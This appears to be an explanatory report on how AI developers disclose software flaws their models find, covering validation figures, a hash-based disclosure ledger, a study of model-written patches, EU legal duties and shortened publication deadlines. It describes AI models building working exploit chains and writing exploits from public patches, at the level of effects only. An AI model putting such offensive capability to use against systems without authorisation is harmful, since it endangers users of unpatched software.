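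OpenAI also works with outside engineers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project in which the security firm's engineers run OpenAI's models on open-source software alongside the software's maintainers. In the first week they found hundreds of bugs and sent 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports to 19 projects. Neither this count nor OpenAI's policy includes the share of findings that fail review, so OpenAI's rate can't be compared with Anthropic's.

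### What Anthropic's figures mean

Anthropic's totals of 2 November 2026 cover a year of findings by all its models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 3,225 |
| Reported in all | 5,087 |

The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six and judged 94.2% of those valid, a figure Anthropic calls the true-positive rate. That rate may not hold for the whole list, where it would mean that Claude had found nearly 36,000 real flaws, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or high in severity, and those may well be more reliable than the rest. The rate also doesn't cover the direct reports, which make up most of what maintainers receive.

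Some valid findings give the maintainer nothing to repair. The firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if somebody has already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, perhaps because outsiders can't normally reach the faulty code. Suppose a firm reviews 100 findings about Larch and judges 94 valid. If 20 of these repeat known flaws and Ines sees no need to fix another 15, she has 59 new flaws to repair, but the true-positive rate is still 94%. The published totals don't separate these groups.

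Duplicates and bugs that nobody intends to fix probably explain part of the gap between the 6,009 findings that the firms confirmed and the 1,862 that went on to maintainers. Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. But its public ledger, which lists findings that it has reported or plans to report, had only 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had already reported 5,087 of those. At most 2,262 of the 4,147 findings in the gap could therefore be waiting. The other 1,885 or more apparently had no entry, and many of them may belong to these two groups.

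The firms can also be wrong. Anthropic considers the number of patches, 629 by that date, a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts, though a slower one. Its count of 733 identifiers, some not yet public, is less useful because one flaw can have both a CVE and an advisory on GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code.

The backlog has grown since the summer. Garrity's June figures were 23,019 candidates and 1,596 reports, of which 467 had gone through validation. He estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to clear the list at that pace. By November, Anthropic had sent 3,491 more reports, roughly 60% of them directly, but the models had added 14,947 candidates. Many candidates will never deserve a report, and nobody can say how many are real flaws until somebody checks them.

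### How the disclosure ledger works

Anthropic can't publish a list of unrepaired flaws without helping attackers. The disclosure ledger lets outsiders check some of its claims later.

It relies on cryptographic fingerprints, usually called hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, which produces 512 bits, or 128 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its fingerprint. It is also infeasible to produce two files with the same fingerprint, since a brute-force search would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

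For the flaw in Larch, Anthropic would write a file containing the project's name, the flaw's type and location, a description, the steps to reproduce it, the severity ratings and a separate fingerprint of the proof of concept. The format fixes the order of the fields and removes stray spaces, so that the same content always gives the same fingerprint. Suppose Anthropic publishes only the file's fingerprint on 1 June. Readers learn nothing about Larch from it, and they can't use it to check a guess about the flaw, because they would have to guess every word of the file. In September, after Ines has released her patch, Anthropic publishes the file. Anyone can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one from June. If they match, Anthropic had written that exact account by 1 June.

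The entry grows in stages:

| Stage | What readers can see |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer knows of the flaw | The fingerprint and the date of commitment |
| After Anthropic has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the maintainer's time to respond has run out | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the type of flaw, with the file itself for checking |

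Anthropic never deletes a fingerprint, but it can mark an entry as withdrawn. It may do this because it has retracted the finding, because the flaw was already known, or only because someone edited the file, which changed the fingerprint and required a new entry. A separate label, "duplicate", covers flaws that Anthropic entered twice. If Anthropic withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, readers see only the fingerprint, the date and the mark, so they can't tell whether the finding was retracted or the file was just edited.

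A matching fingerprint doesn't prove that the flaw is real, since a mistaken report has a fingerprint too. It also can't prove that a model found the flaw without help. Anthropic takes the date of commitment from its own records, and acknowledges that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. To prove a date firmly, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger that someone other than Anthropic saved at the time.

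The ledger doesn't show that every finding is listed either, because Anthropic decides what to enter. The company could in principle enter a hundred doubtful findings and reveal only the ten that proved correct, though readers would see ninety fingerprints without a file. In June, Garrity noticed that the ledger left out a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. Anthropic has since added it. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but anyone could check the ledger for the omission.

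### What a good report contains

Ines has never met the people who write to her, and has to decide quickly whether to believe them. The two companies' policies and the fields in Anthropic's files together suggest that a good report should contain:

- the project and the exact versions that have the flaw
- the type of flaw and its place in the code
- what an attacker could do with it, such as taking control of a picture frame
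- steps that reproduce the failure, with a proof of concept and, if possible, a ready-made environment to run it in
- the severity rating and who made it
- a statement that an AI system found the flaw, if one did
- a proposed patch, if there is one, with a label saying where it came from

The steps to reproduce the failure probably save the most time, because Ines can run them without relying on anyone's reasoning. It is harder to judge how useful the proposed patch is.

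### Whether an attached patch helps

Anthropic includes a patch when it has the source code and its tools produce one, and offers to work with the maintainer on a finished version. The best-known test of model-written patches is in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, a company that sells a password manager. They chose six serious flaws in open-source software, including Google's Chrome and the Linux kernel. All six had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training. They deliberately picked flaws whose real repairs had involved several files, functions or paths through the code.

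OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to patch each flaw 540 times, with 20 attempts for every combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. Depending on the way of working, the model had to write the patch in one go, could revise it with the help of a checking program, or could explore freely. Some prompts contained correct guidance about the cause or the repair, and others wrong guidance. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model appeared to have looked up the real patch.

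According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining patches fixed the flaw without changing the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed something else, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Each attempt cost between two and three dollars, not including the cost of checking the patch.

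Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, reports that models closed the flaw in 65.0% of attempts with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. They often followed wrong instructions even when their own tests contradicted them. If Claude has misunderstood the flaw in Larch, its patch will probably be wrong, and so may any patch that Ines's own AI tool writes from the explanation in Claude's report.

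More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile, because they blocked the demonstrated attack but left the underlying weakness in place. In Larch, such a patch might reject photographs that resemble Claude's example but still not check the measurement. 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs*, the research group that ran the study, reports on its web page that 17% of all patches repaired the flaw robustly.

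Critics have found some problems that would raise the result and others that would lower it. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler's guide for the Open Source Security Foundation, summarises a review by Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits found that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix or not to run tests, and that the models used only their default reasoning settings. It calculated that 86% of the patches it counted, 2,634 of 3,067, blocked the exploit that came with the task. It also made clear that blocking one exploit isn't a full repair, so 86% is much too high as a repair rate. 1Password has since acknowledged feedback that its constraints may have held the models back.

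But the grading probably made some patches look better than they were. The two models graded their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a very hostile blog post, shows from the paper itself that these grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux task, 248 patches repeated a known programming error, and the graders caught 24 of them. The error came from the Linux maintainers' first repair, which the researchers had given the graders as the correct answer. People evidently get complex repairs wrong too, but the study didn't measure how often, so nobody knows whether 26% is worse than a hurried maintainer would do.

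Several of the people in this argument have an interest in its outcome. 1Password launched its research group with the study and advertises its products beside the results. Hussain (2026) notes in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that all three researchers had come from Trail of Bits, and that what they called peer review was a reading by three people in the industry. Hussain also used to work at Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits is OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, and the study criticises two patches from that project.

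The 26% is best read as a result for difficult flaws, tested under partly unhelpful conditions with models that are no longer the strongest. The researchers tested neither Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. Wheeler also cites PatchBench, a benchmark with a broader mix of flaws in C and C++ programs. The best AI agent repaired 59% of those flaws, and none of the agents could repair another 31%. He adds that AI can be especially good at repairs to one line or a few neighbouring lines.

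Adding the missing check in Larch is a repair of that kind, so an attached patch would probably save Ines time. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that when a flaw runs through several files, a reviewer often has to learn as much to judge a patch as to write a correct one. For a flaw like that, the proof of concept and an accurate account of the cause would help Ines more than a patch.

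## Whom the developer tells and what happens if nobody answers

Once a flaw in Larch is confirmed, Anthropic still has to tell someone who can fix it. It could mistakenly write to Northgate, which sells the picture frames but doesn't control the code. It could post the flaw on Larch's public bug list, where attackers would read it as soon as Ines did. Ines may be away for a month, or she may read the report and decide the flaw isn't worth fixing.

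Anthropic and OpenAI have each published rules for these situations. Google's closest equivalent comes from Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in any company's products and works with Google DeepMind on Big Sleep, an AI bug-finder. The team's rules, published as answers to common questions (Google Project Zero, 2019) and last revised in July 2025, don't mention AI.

### Which software a developer may test

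Anthropic's rules cover open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic has "obtained appropriate authorization" for security research. Anyone may read Larch's code, so Anthropic doesn't have to ask Ines before it starts. If Northgate keeps the rest of the picture frame's software secret, Anthropic needs permission to look for flaws in it. A bug bounty can supply that permission, because the vendor has invited strangers to test its products under stated rules. But Anthropic doesn't define "appropriate", so outsiders can't tell how general an invitation can be and still count.

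OpenAI includes commercial software without any such condition, and Project Zero's rules don't require permission either. Anthropic's restriction is easier to defend legally, but it gives the company's red team less freedom to look for flaws in software from small vendors with no bounty and no security staff. Those vendors are probably more likely than Microsoft to have serious flaws.

Since October 2026, open-source projects have been able to sign up for free, periodic vulnerability scans by Anthropic's strongest models (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers who have signed up at least expect the reports and have had time to think about who will read them.

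### Finding the right person

Project Zero sends each report to whoever is responsible for developing the fix. For Larch that is Ines, even though the people at risk are Northgate's customers. If Northgate had introduced the flaw by changing its own copy of Larch, Northgate would get the report.

The finder then needs a private way to report the flaw. OpenAI generally follows the recipient's procedure and prefers a vendor's security email address or GitHub's private reporting form to public bug lists, which it avoids. It also generally stays out of bug bounties, and the little that vendors publish about payments is consistent with this. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for version 156 of the Chrome browser, lists the reward as "N/A" for a flaw from OpenAI and for several from Xinyang Ge, an Anthropic researcher. Another flaw in that release earned its finder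 $10,000.

The finder's colleagues may have an interest in the flaw too. OpenAI restricts access to its disclosure mailing list, but it also checks its own use of the affected software, so it could remove Larch from its systems before Northgate knows about the flaw. Google Project Zero rejects this kind of head start. Normally, only the team and a few engineers who work with it part-time see a report before publication. When the flaw is in Chrome or Android, the team reports it through the same procedure as an outsider, which it admits can be awkward at work.

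An AI developer with thousands of unpublished findings can repeatedly protect its own servers from flaws it knows about, an advantage its competitors and customers don't get. It is hard to blame a company for protecting itself this way, but Anthropic's policy doesn't address the repeated advantage.

### Who else hears about the flaw

Northgate would like to hear about the flaw in Larch at the same time as Ines, so that it can prepare an update. Project Zero turns down such requests by default and asks vendors not to share its reports unnecessarily. In its experience, embargoes among several parties lead to leaks and slower patches, and nobody applies consistent rules about whom to include. Anthropic is more willing to tell additional parties, and if a pattern affects many projects, it aims to notify all of them before it publishes. *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server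 firmware* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such a case, involving the code underlying most server firmware.

Project Zero began a trial of brief public notices that give companies like Northgate early warning of a flaw. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the name of the vendor or project, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. Big Sleep joined the trial. If Northgate saw Larch on the list, it could ask Ines what was coming and set aside time to build an update, without learning where the flaw was.

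In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier, who had defended full disclosure in 2001, reported mixed feelings about the change. Project Zero argues that attackers gain nothing useful from a notice that a product has a flaw, because everybody knows that all complex software has flaws. This is convincing for a product as large as Android, but less so for a small component that does one job, and some notices name such components. An attacker with a capable model can now search one of those overnight, so the argument has probably weakened since July 2025.

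The trial was still running on 3 November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 open reports that had not reached their deadlines, 33 of them with Apple. Another six were overdue, one with Samsung and five concerning Google's own Android system and Pixel phones. The oldest of those five dated from 17 March. Google is therefore publishing its own product teams' missed deadlines, which a company would normally keep private.

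OpenAI reserves the right to share a flaw with national response teams, known as CERTs, or with CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, even if the vendor doesn't agree. Anthropic involves an outside coordinator mainly when nobody answers.

### Large batches, labels and credit

A model can produce more reports in a day than a volunteer can read in a year. Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with the maintainer before sending a project large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already using. Neither OpenAI nor Project Zero makes a comparable promise, and OpenAI lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles. Project Zero's list includes 14 reports that Apple received on 25 August 2026. Apple has staff to handle them, but the same batch would take up Ines's evenings for months.

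Anthropic and OpenAI both promise human review, with the exceptions already described. Project Zero's rules, written for human finders, don't mention it.

Anthropic also labels every report that began with an AI system. The label helps Ines decide how sceptical to be, but it could once have led a maintainer to discard a good report, since Anthropic says maintainers used to get "mostly slop" from language models. OpenAI instead has a rule about credit. It usually names "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark" as the finder, but can name particular people or AI agents where that fits.

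Public credits are too inconsistent to show how much AI was involved. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.5.2 and iPadOS 26.5.2* (2026) credits one flaw to Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini "with Claude, Anthropic", and three others to OpenAI Codex Security, not Aardvark. SecurityWeek counted these four of the 37 fixes as apparently found with AI, but other finders may have used a model without mentioning it. Google's Chrome notes add "assisted by Claude" to Ge's credit for one flaw but give only his name for others.

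### Silence, refusal and disagreement

The three sets of rules differ most when the recipient doesn't cooperate:

| Situation | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers | Aims to try an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes when the maintainer's time runs out | May tell the authorities or the public | Publishes at the deadline |
| The vendor won't repair the flaw | No separate rule | May publish | Publishes the report with its own assessment of the vendor's answer |
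| The two sides disagree about severity | Usually accepts the maintainer's view | May publish | No separate rule, because such disagreements are rare |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Much shorter deadline, whatever the maintainer's rating | May publish | Much shorter deadline |

If Ines doesn't answer Anthropic's message, a coordinator such as CERT/CC may know another way to reach her or someone else who can change Larch's code, but it can't make her write a patch. If Larch turns out to be abandoned, keeping the flaw secret helps nobody for long, and publishing it at least lets Northgate know to remove the program from its frames.

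When a vendor refuses to issue a patch, Project Zero opens the report to everyone under the status "WontFix", because the vendor is in effect treating the flaw as an ordinary bug, and people discuss ordinary bugs in public. The team says vendors have assessed its reports more carefully since it adopted this approach. The rule suits large companies that might otherwise dismiss a report, but it suits Ines less well, because she may accept that the flaw is serious and not have time to fix it, and the rule treats both cases the same way.

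Project Zero replies that publishing a few unrepaired flaws does little harm, because this usually reveals only part of what an attacker needs, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could have found another way in. That argument is weaker now that the strongest models can sometimes turn a bug report into an exploit for a few hundred dollars, a job that used to take scarce experts weeks.

Anthropic has good reason to defer to maintainers on how severe a flaw is, since outside firms lowered well over a third of the ratings that Claude had set at critical. But under Anthropic's new rules a lower rating also means a longer deadline, so by deferring, Anthropic gives more time to any maintainer who understates a flaw. OpenAI's approach is almost the opposite, as it treats a material disagreement over severity or patching as a possible reason to go public.

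OpenAI's remaining grounds for publishing without consent are so broad that it is hard to think of a case they exclude. They include a vendor's failure to act with "appropriate diligence", a legal requirement, and the protection of the rights, safety or property of OpenAI, its users, third parties or the public interest.

### The five attacks of October 2026

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic published accounts of five attacks that an unreleased research model had built against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. They ran only in the laboratory, and Anthropic had reported every flaw to its vendor first. The table combines the vendors' own notices with The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) and with Baran (2026), in *Claude AI Builds One-Click Chrome and 0-Click Linux Exploit Chains*:

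| Software | What the attacker could do | Date of the report | Vendor's known response | Date of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a Mac | Run programs on the computer after one visit to a web page | Unclear | Credited Ge and Claude for some fixes | 20 October |
| Safari | Read data from other websites where the user is signed in, such as email | Unknown | Confirmed the report the same day | 29 June |
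| Android | Copy photos and other data from a locked phone in the attacker's hands | Unknown | None on record | Unknown |
| Windows | Crash certain servers over the network and keep them down | Unknown | None on record | April |
| Linux | Take full control of certain servers over the network without logging in | Unknown | None on record | 15 October |

The column of report dates is nearly empty, and without those dates nobody can calculate how long a vendor took. Only Google's notes for Chrome come close to supplying them. Google dates three critical reports from Ge to 5 and 6 October and another to 8 October, and it released the fixes on 20 October, within about two weeks. Those flaws are in different parts of Chrome from the ones Anthropic's attack used, so the dates probably belong to other findings, but they do show how quickly Google can work.

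Anthropic says that by the release of Chrome 156, Google had fixed 62 of the flaws Anthropic found, all of high or critical severity. Thirteen of them let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that Anthropic had left out of its Firefox test in April. Google (2026) credited Ge with finding a critical flaw in its September notes, so the fixes came over several releases. Chrome 156 alone contained 353 security fixes, and Google's public credits to Ge and Claude don't account for all 62.

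Of these vendors, only Apple's first reply to Anthropic is on record, in Baran's account. Apple's policy is not to discuss or confirm a flaw publicly until it has investigated and a patch is available. In its advisory, Apple credits Anthropic with finding one flaw in the engine that runs Safari, although the attack used more than one weakness. Apple describes that flaw's effect only as possible memory corruption. In other entries, it warns that a malicious website might take data from other sites, but it credits those flaws to other finders.

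MacRumors' *Apple Released iOS 26.5.2 Security Fixes Early to Thwart AI-Assisted Hacks* (2026) reports that Apple moved the fixes forward from a later update to shorten the time between announcing and delivering them. Apple knew of no attacks that used the flaws, and didn't say which flaws prompted the early release.

Anthropic says Google repaired the Android flaws, but no other public source confirms it. The Hacker News found no public record of the repair, so the date isn't public either. The test phone was a Google Pixel 9.

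The public CVE entries for the Windows and Linux flaws don't quite match Anthropic's descriptions. Baran points out that the Windows entry names a different component from the one in Anthropic's account and doesn't name a finder. The Linux entry describes a repair to ordinary network code and doesn't mention the optional feature that Anthropic says a server must be using. Short entries often leave out details, so these differences may mean little, but the link between each attack and its CVE depends on Anthropic's account.

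If that account is right, the Linux attack is the most serious of the five. In Anthropic's test, the attack took 53 minutes and needed nothing from the server's owner. It also goes beyond what Mythos Preview could do in April, when it could take over certain FreeBSD servers remotely but couldn't do the same with any of the flaws it had found in the Linux kernel. Outsiders can confirm several of the patches and credits, but they can't check how much of the work the model did alone. Anthropic mentions "little human involvement" without saying what people did at each step.

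iPhone owners had four months to install Apple's update before Anthropic explained the danger, while operators of Linux servers had 12 days and Chrome users had one week. A week was short for an attack that worked on an ordinary installation of Chrome. Google had said that Chrome 156 would reach people over "days/weeks", and it may keep its own bug details restricted until most users have the fix. For reports from January 2027, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The October reports fall under its earlier rules, and Google may have agreed to the publication date.

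### Policies that the developers can set aside

Nobody outside these companies can enforce their policies. OpenAI states that its policy creates no contract and gives nobody any rights, and that the company may change or depart from it. Anthropic mostly describes what it "aims" to do or "generally" does. It may adjust a deadline if events are beyond its control or a repair is exceptionally complex, and promises to explain the change "as appropriate". If Anthropic published the flaw in Larch two weeks early, Ines could complain and other maintainers might trust the company less, but the policy would give her no other remedy.

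OpenAI set no fixed timetable when it introduced the policy in 2025. It explained that the more complicated flaws it expected its models to find might take closer collaboration and more time to repair properly. It called the choice "developer-friendly" and said it would work out suitable norms with maintainers. Anthropic likewise refers to the pace and scale at which AI tools find flaws.

OpenAI's reasons have some merit. A rule designed for one flaw in one program can fail badly when a model finds the same mistake in 200 programs, and in 2025 nobody had much experience with that. But these reasons only support giving vendors more time, and don't explain why OpenAI should also be free to protect its own property by publishing sooner than a vendor wants. Open timetables have also worked poorly in the past. For over a decade before Project Zero existed, its future researchers let vendors set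 the date, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came.

Project Zero also has discretion to make exceptions, but it publishes a list of them with the name of each flaw and the length of each extension. It has made 10 exceptions in 2,103 cases, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown and four flaws in phone modems. A vendor that asks for more time can look up what others got. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a comparable list in its policy, although publishing one after the repairs would take them little effort and wouldn't help attackers.

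### What the law requires of the vendor

Vendors also had few legal duties until recently. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues write in *Get Ready* (2026), a law firm's guide, that companies had handled vulnerability disclosure mainly through voluntary efforts. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of connected hardware and software, has begun to change this.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell such products in the EU have had to tell the authorities about severe security incidents and about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited flaw is due no later than 14 days after a remedy is available.

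A private report from a red team doesn't normally trigger this duty. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it. Anthropic's working attack on Chrome wouldn't qualify because it took place in a laboratory. If Anthropic gave Northgate good evidence that criminals were already taking over picture frames through Larch, Northgate would have to act within a day. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a customer's complaint or a press report can trigger the duty in the same way, and that the duty continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product.

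Ravia and Hammer (2026), in *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, summarise the duty as covering any exploited flaw in the manufacturer's product. Northgate therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that Ines wrote the faulty code. Ines, who sells nothing, presumably doesn't have a manufacturer's duty.

Most of the Act's other requirements, including the duty to handle vulnerabilities, apply from 11 December 2027. Sources differ on how long that duty lasts. The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* refers to a product's full operational lifecycle, whereas the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the duty ends with the support period. The firm's reading is probably safer, since it draws on the Commission's July 2026 guidance. If the firm is right, an old picture frame could remain on someone's wall for years after Northgate's duty to repair it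 ends.

Until December 2027, a vendor that ignores a private report doesn't breach the Act's reporting rules unless someone uses the flaw in an attack. The main pressure on such a vendor is still the finder's threat to publish, and the Act doesn't specify when Anthropic, OpenAI or Google may do so.

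## How long vendors get before publication, and why the period was cut

No law sets the date of publication, so finders choose it, and for most of the past decade they usually gave vendors 90 days. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* credits Google's Project Zero with popularizing that period. Vendors have fought over the convention.

In 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software because the 90 days had run out, although Microsoft hadn't finished its patch. Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, as Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice* recalls. Microsoft's complaint was understandable, because its customers now had a publicly known flaw and no update. But if researchers extended the deadline whenever a vendor was still working on a patch, any vendor could keep delaying publication by saying it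 needed more time.

In 2021, Project Zero relaxed its rule with a policy called "90+30", which gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the update before Project Zero published the details. The 22 September 2025 version of OpenAI's policy is more lenient towards vendors. It sets no fixed dates, and OpenAI usually publishes only once the vendor or maintainer has agreed.

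In 2026 the trend reversed. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux computers, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August. The Linux kernel project was already publishing reports that seem to be AI-generated immediately, reasoning that attackers can presumably find whatever an AI can. GNOME considered that unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to drop everything.

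Two of the best-known finders then announced shorter deadlines, Project Zero on 13 November and Anthropic on 16 November.

### Anthropic's old and new rules

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies the new periods to flaws reported on or after 1 January 2027:

| Situation | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | Publication after 90 days | Publication after 30 days |
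| Any other flaw | Publication after 90 days | Publication after 45 days |
| Nobody answers the report | Referral to an outside coordinator after 30 days | Referral after 15 days |
| A patch is available | Full technical details 45 days later | Full technical details 30 days later |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

A maintainer who is making progress as the deadline approaches can still ask for another 14 days. For a flaw that attackers are exploiting, Anthropic may add 7 days to the original 7.

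Suppose Anthropic reports the flaw in Larch to Ines on 4 January 2027, and everyone agrees that its severity is high. If she doesn't answer, Anthropic asks a coordinator for help on 19 January and publishes on 3 February. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have first asked a coordinator for help on 3 February, and the deadline for publication would have been 4 April.

If Ines answers and is partway through a repair, she can ask for an extension to 17 February. If she persuades Anthropic that the flaw is only of medium severity, the deadline becomes 18 February. If criminals are already taking over picture frames, Anthropic aims to publish on 11 January, or on 18 January if Ines needs the extra week.

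Suppose Ines releases a patch on 20 January. Anthropic holds back the full technical details until 19 February, which gives Northgate a month to build the patch into an update for its frames. Under the old rules, Northgate would have had until 6 March.

Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines. A serious flaw reported on 31 December can therefore stay secret until 31 March, while one reported on 1 January is due for publication on 31 January.

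The policy's wording is also less clear than the table suggests. In June 2026 Garrity pointed out that in the old policy Anthropic promised to share details after 90 days or after a patch, "whichever comes first", but elsewhere promised to wait 45 days after a patch. He called these statements contradictory. They are compatible if Anthropic shares a short notice first and the full technical account later, which is probably what it means. But Anthropic has never said what belongs in each, and the new policy repeats both sentences with shorter periods.

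The difference matters most near the deadline. If Ines releases her patch on 2 February, Anthropic holds the full account until 4 March. If she releases it on 4 February, Anthropic will already have published something on 3 February, and the policy doesn't specify how much that would reveal about a flaw with no patch.

### Project Zero's simpler clock

Project Zero has dropped such distinctions. Under its new policy, which *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls "Full X", it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. X is currently 90 and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

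One reason is that the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. It often had to write to a vendor several times to settle whether a single flaw counted as fixed, whereas a computer can apply a fixed date without that correspondence. Project Zero still makes exceptions for flaws that attackers are using or that somebody else has made public. It will also publish early if the vendor asks, and may occasionally allow more time for hardware flaws.

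Project Zero also disagrees with Anthropic about severity. Silvanovich argues that a flaw's severity affects how much damage an attacker can do with it, but not how likely the attacker is to find it. That is true, but severity alone doesn't favour an early or a late publication date, because a severe flaw does more harm both if an attacker finds it while it is still secret and if the finder publishes it before a patch exists.

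Severity does matter when maintainers are short of time. If Ines has two flaws to repair, she should start with the worse one, and Anthropic's deadlines encourage this because they depend on severity. Vendors told Project Zero that a strict deadline could lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. But Project Zero's rule gives no one a reason to argue for a lower severity rating to gain two weeks.

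### Whether waiting after the patch still helps

The two also disagree about how long to wait after the patch. Project Zero thinks attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that users should assume an exploit exists as soon as the patch is released, although Silvanovich calls that an imperfect model. On this view, the 30-day wait gives users a false sense of secrecy.

Demonstrations support Project Zero's position. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at NIST and two universities, cites a case in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks on six Firefox releases from information that was public when each came out.

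Records of actual attacks are less clear. Lbath and colleagues looked at flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed as exploited within 90 days of their public record. In every year from 2022 to 2026, the median flaw took 2 to 5 days to reach the list. The share listed by the day of the record ranged from 24% to 30%, with no trend. Public exploit code took a median of 5 days to appear in 2026, compared with 1 or 2 days in 2020 to 2025.

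Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports contrary figures from the security firm VulnCheck. For half of the flaws that attackers used in the first half of 2026, the first confirmed attack came within 80 days of disclosure, compared with 120 days a year earlier. Both results can be true, because Lbath and colleagues left out flaws that reached the list after more than 90 days, and the drop from 120 days to 80 could have happened largely among those. Neither result shows how many attackers used a model.

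A 30-day wait therefore probably still protects some users from less capable attackers, but it is too short for many of the people it is meant to help. Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which a patch for ordinary office software could take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines, and people who own devices such as digital picture frames are unlikely to patch them faster.

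### How often a second person finds the same flaw

Anthropic's main argument for the earlier deadlines is that when one model can find a flaw, someone running another model is increasingly likely to find it too. The 90-day period was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months. Once someone else finds the flaw, keeping it secret leaves users uninformed and no longer protects them from attackers.

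The chance that someone else finds a secret flaw depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. If, for illustration, each flaw has a constant 1% chance of being found again each day, independent of other days, the chance of at least one rediscovery in *n* days is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The last column uses an older estimate, which Lbath and colleagues cite, that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year.

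| Days of secrecy | Found again at an invented 1% a day | Found again at 5.7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.5% |
| 45 | 36.4% | 0.7% |
| 60 | 45.3% | 1.0% |
| 90 | 59.5% | 1.4% |

At the older rate, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 would prevent about one rediscovery for every hundred flaws, which is a poor reason to hurry thousands of maintainers. The case would be strong at a rediscovery rate of 1% a day, because the cut would then prevent about 34 per hundred. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it hasn't published a rate.

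Older measurements don't settle the matter, because they were made years before language models could find flaws in real software. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) used more than 2,600 flaws and concluded that rediscovery was more common than the 1% to 9% reported in earlier work.

The most useful recent evidence comes from people who receive the reports. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) is a discussion on a mailing list for open-source security. In April, Lang (2026), who works at the software company Red Hat, wrote there that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws within the embargo period. In May, Bagnall (2026) estimated that Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, was receiving reports of "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs more than once. Two companies also independently found the same flaw in server firmware.

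Bagnall didn't say how long Samba's repeats took to arrive. If they all came within 90 days, a constant rate would be about 0.45% a day, and roughly 13% of flaws would be reported again within 30 days. That rate is about half the invented one in the table, but far above the old estimate. It also rests on one person's impression of one project, and Samba may attract more researchers than most. Another contributor to the discussion saw little evidence of duplicates, having reported about a dozen flaws to one major project without anyone calling any of them a repeat.

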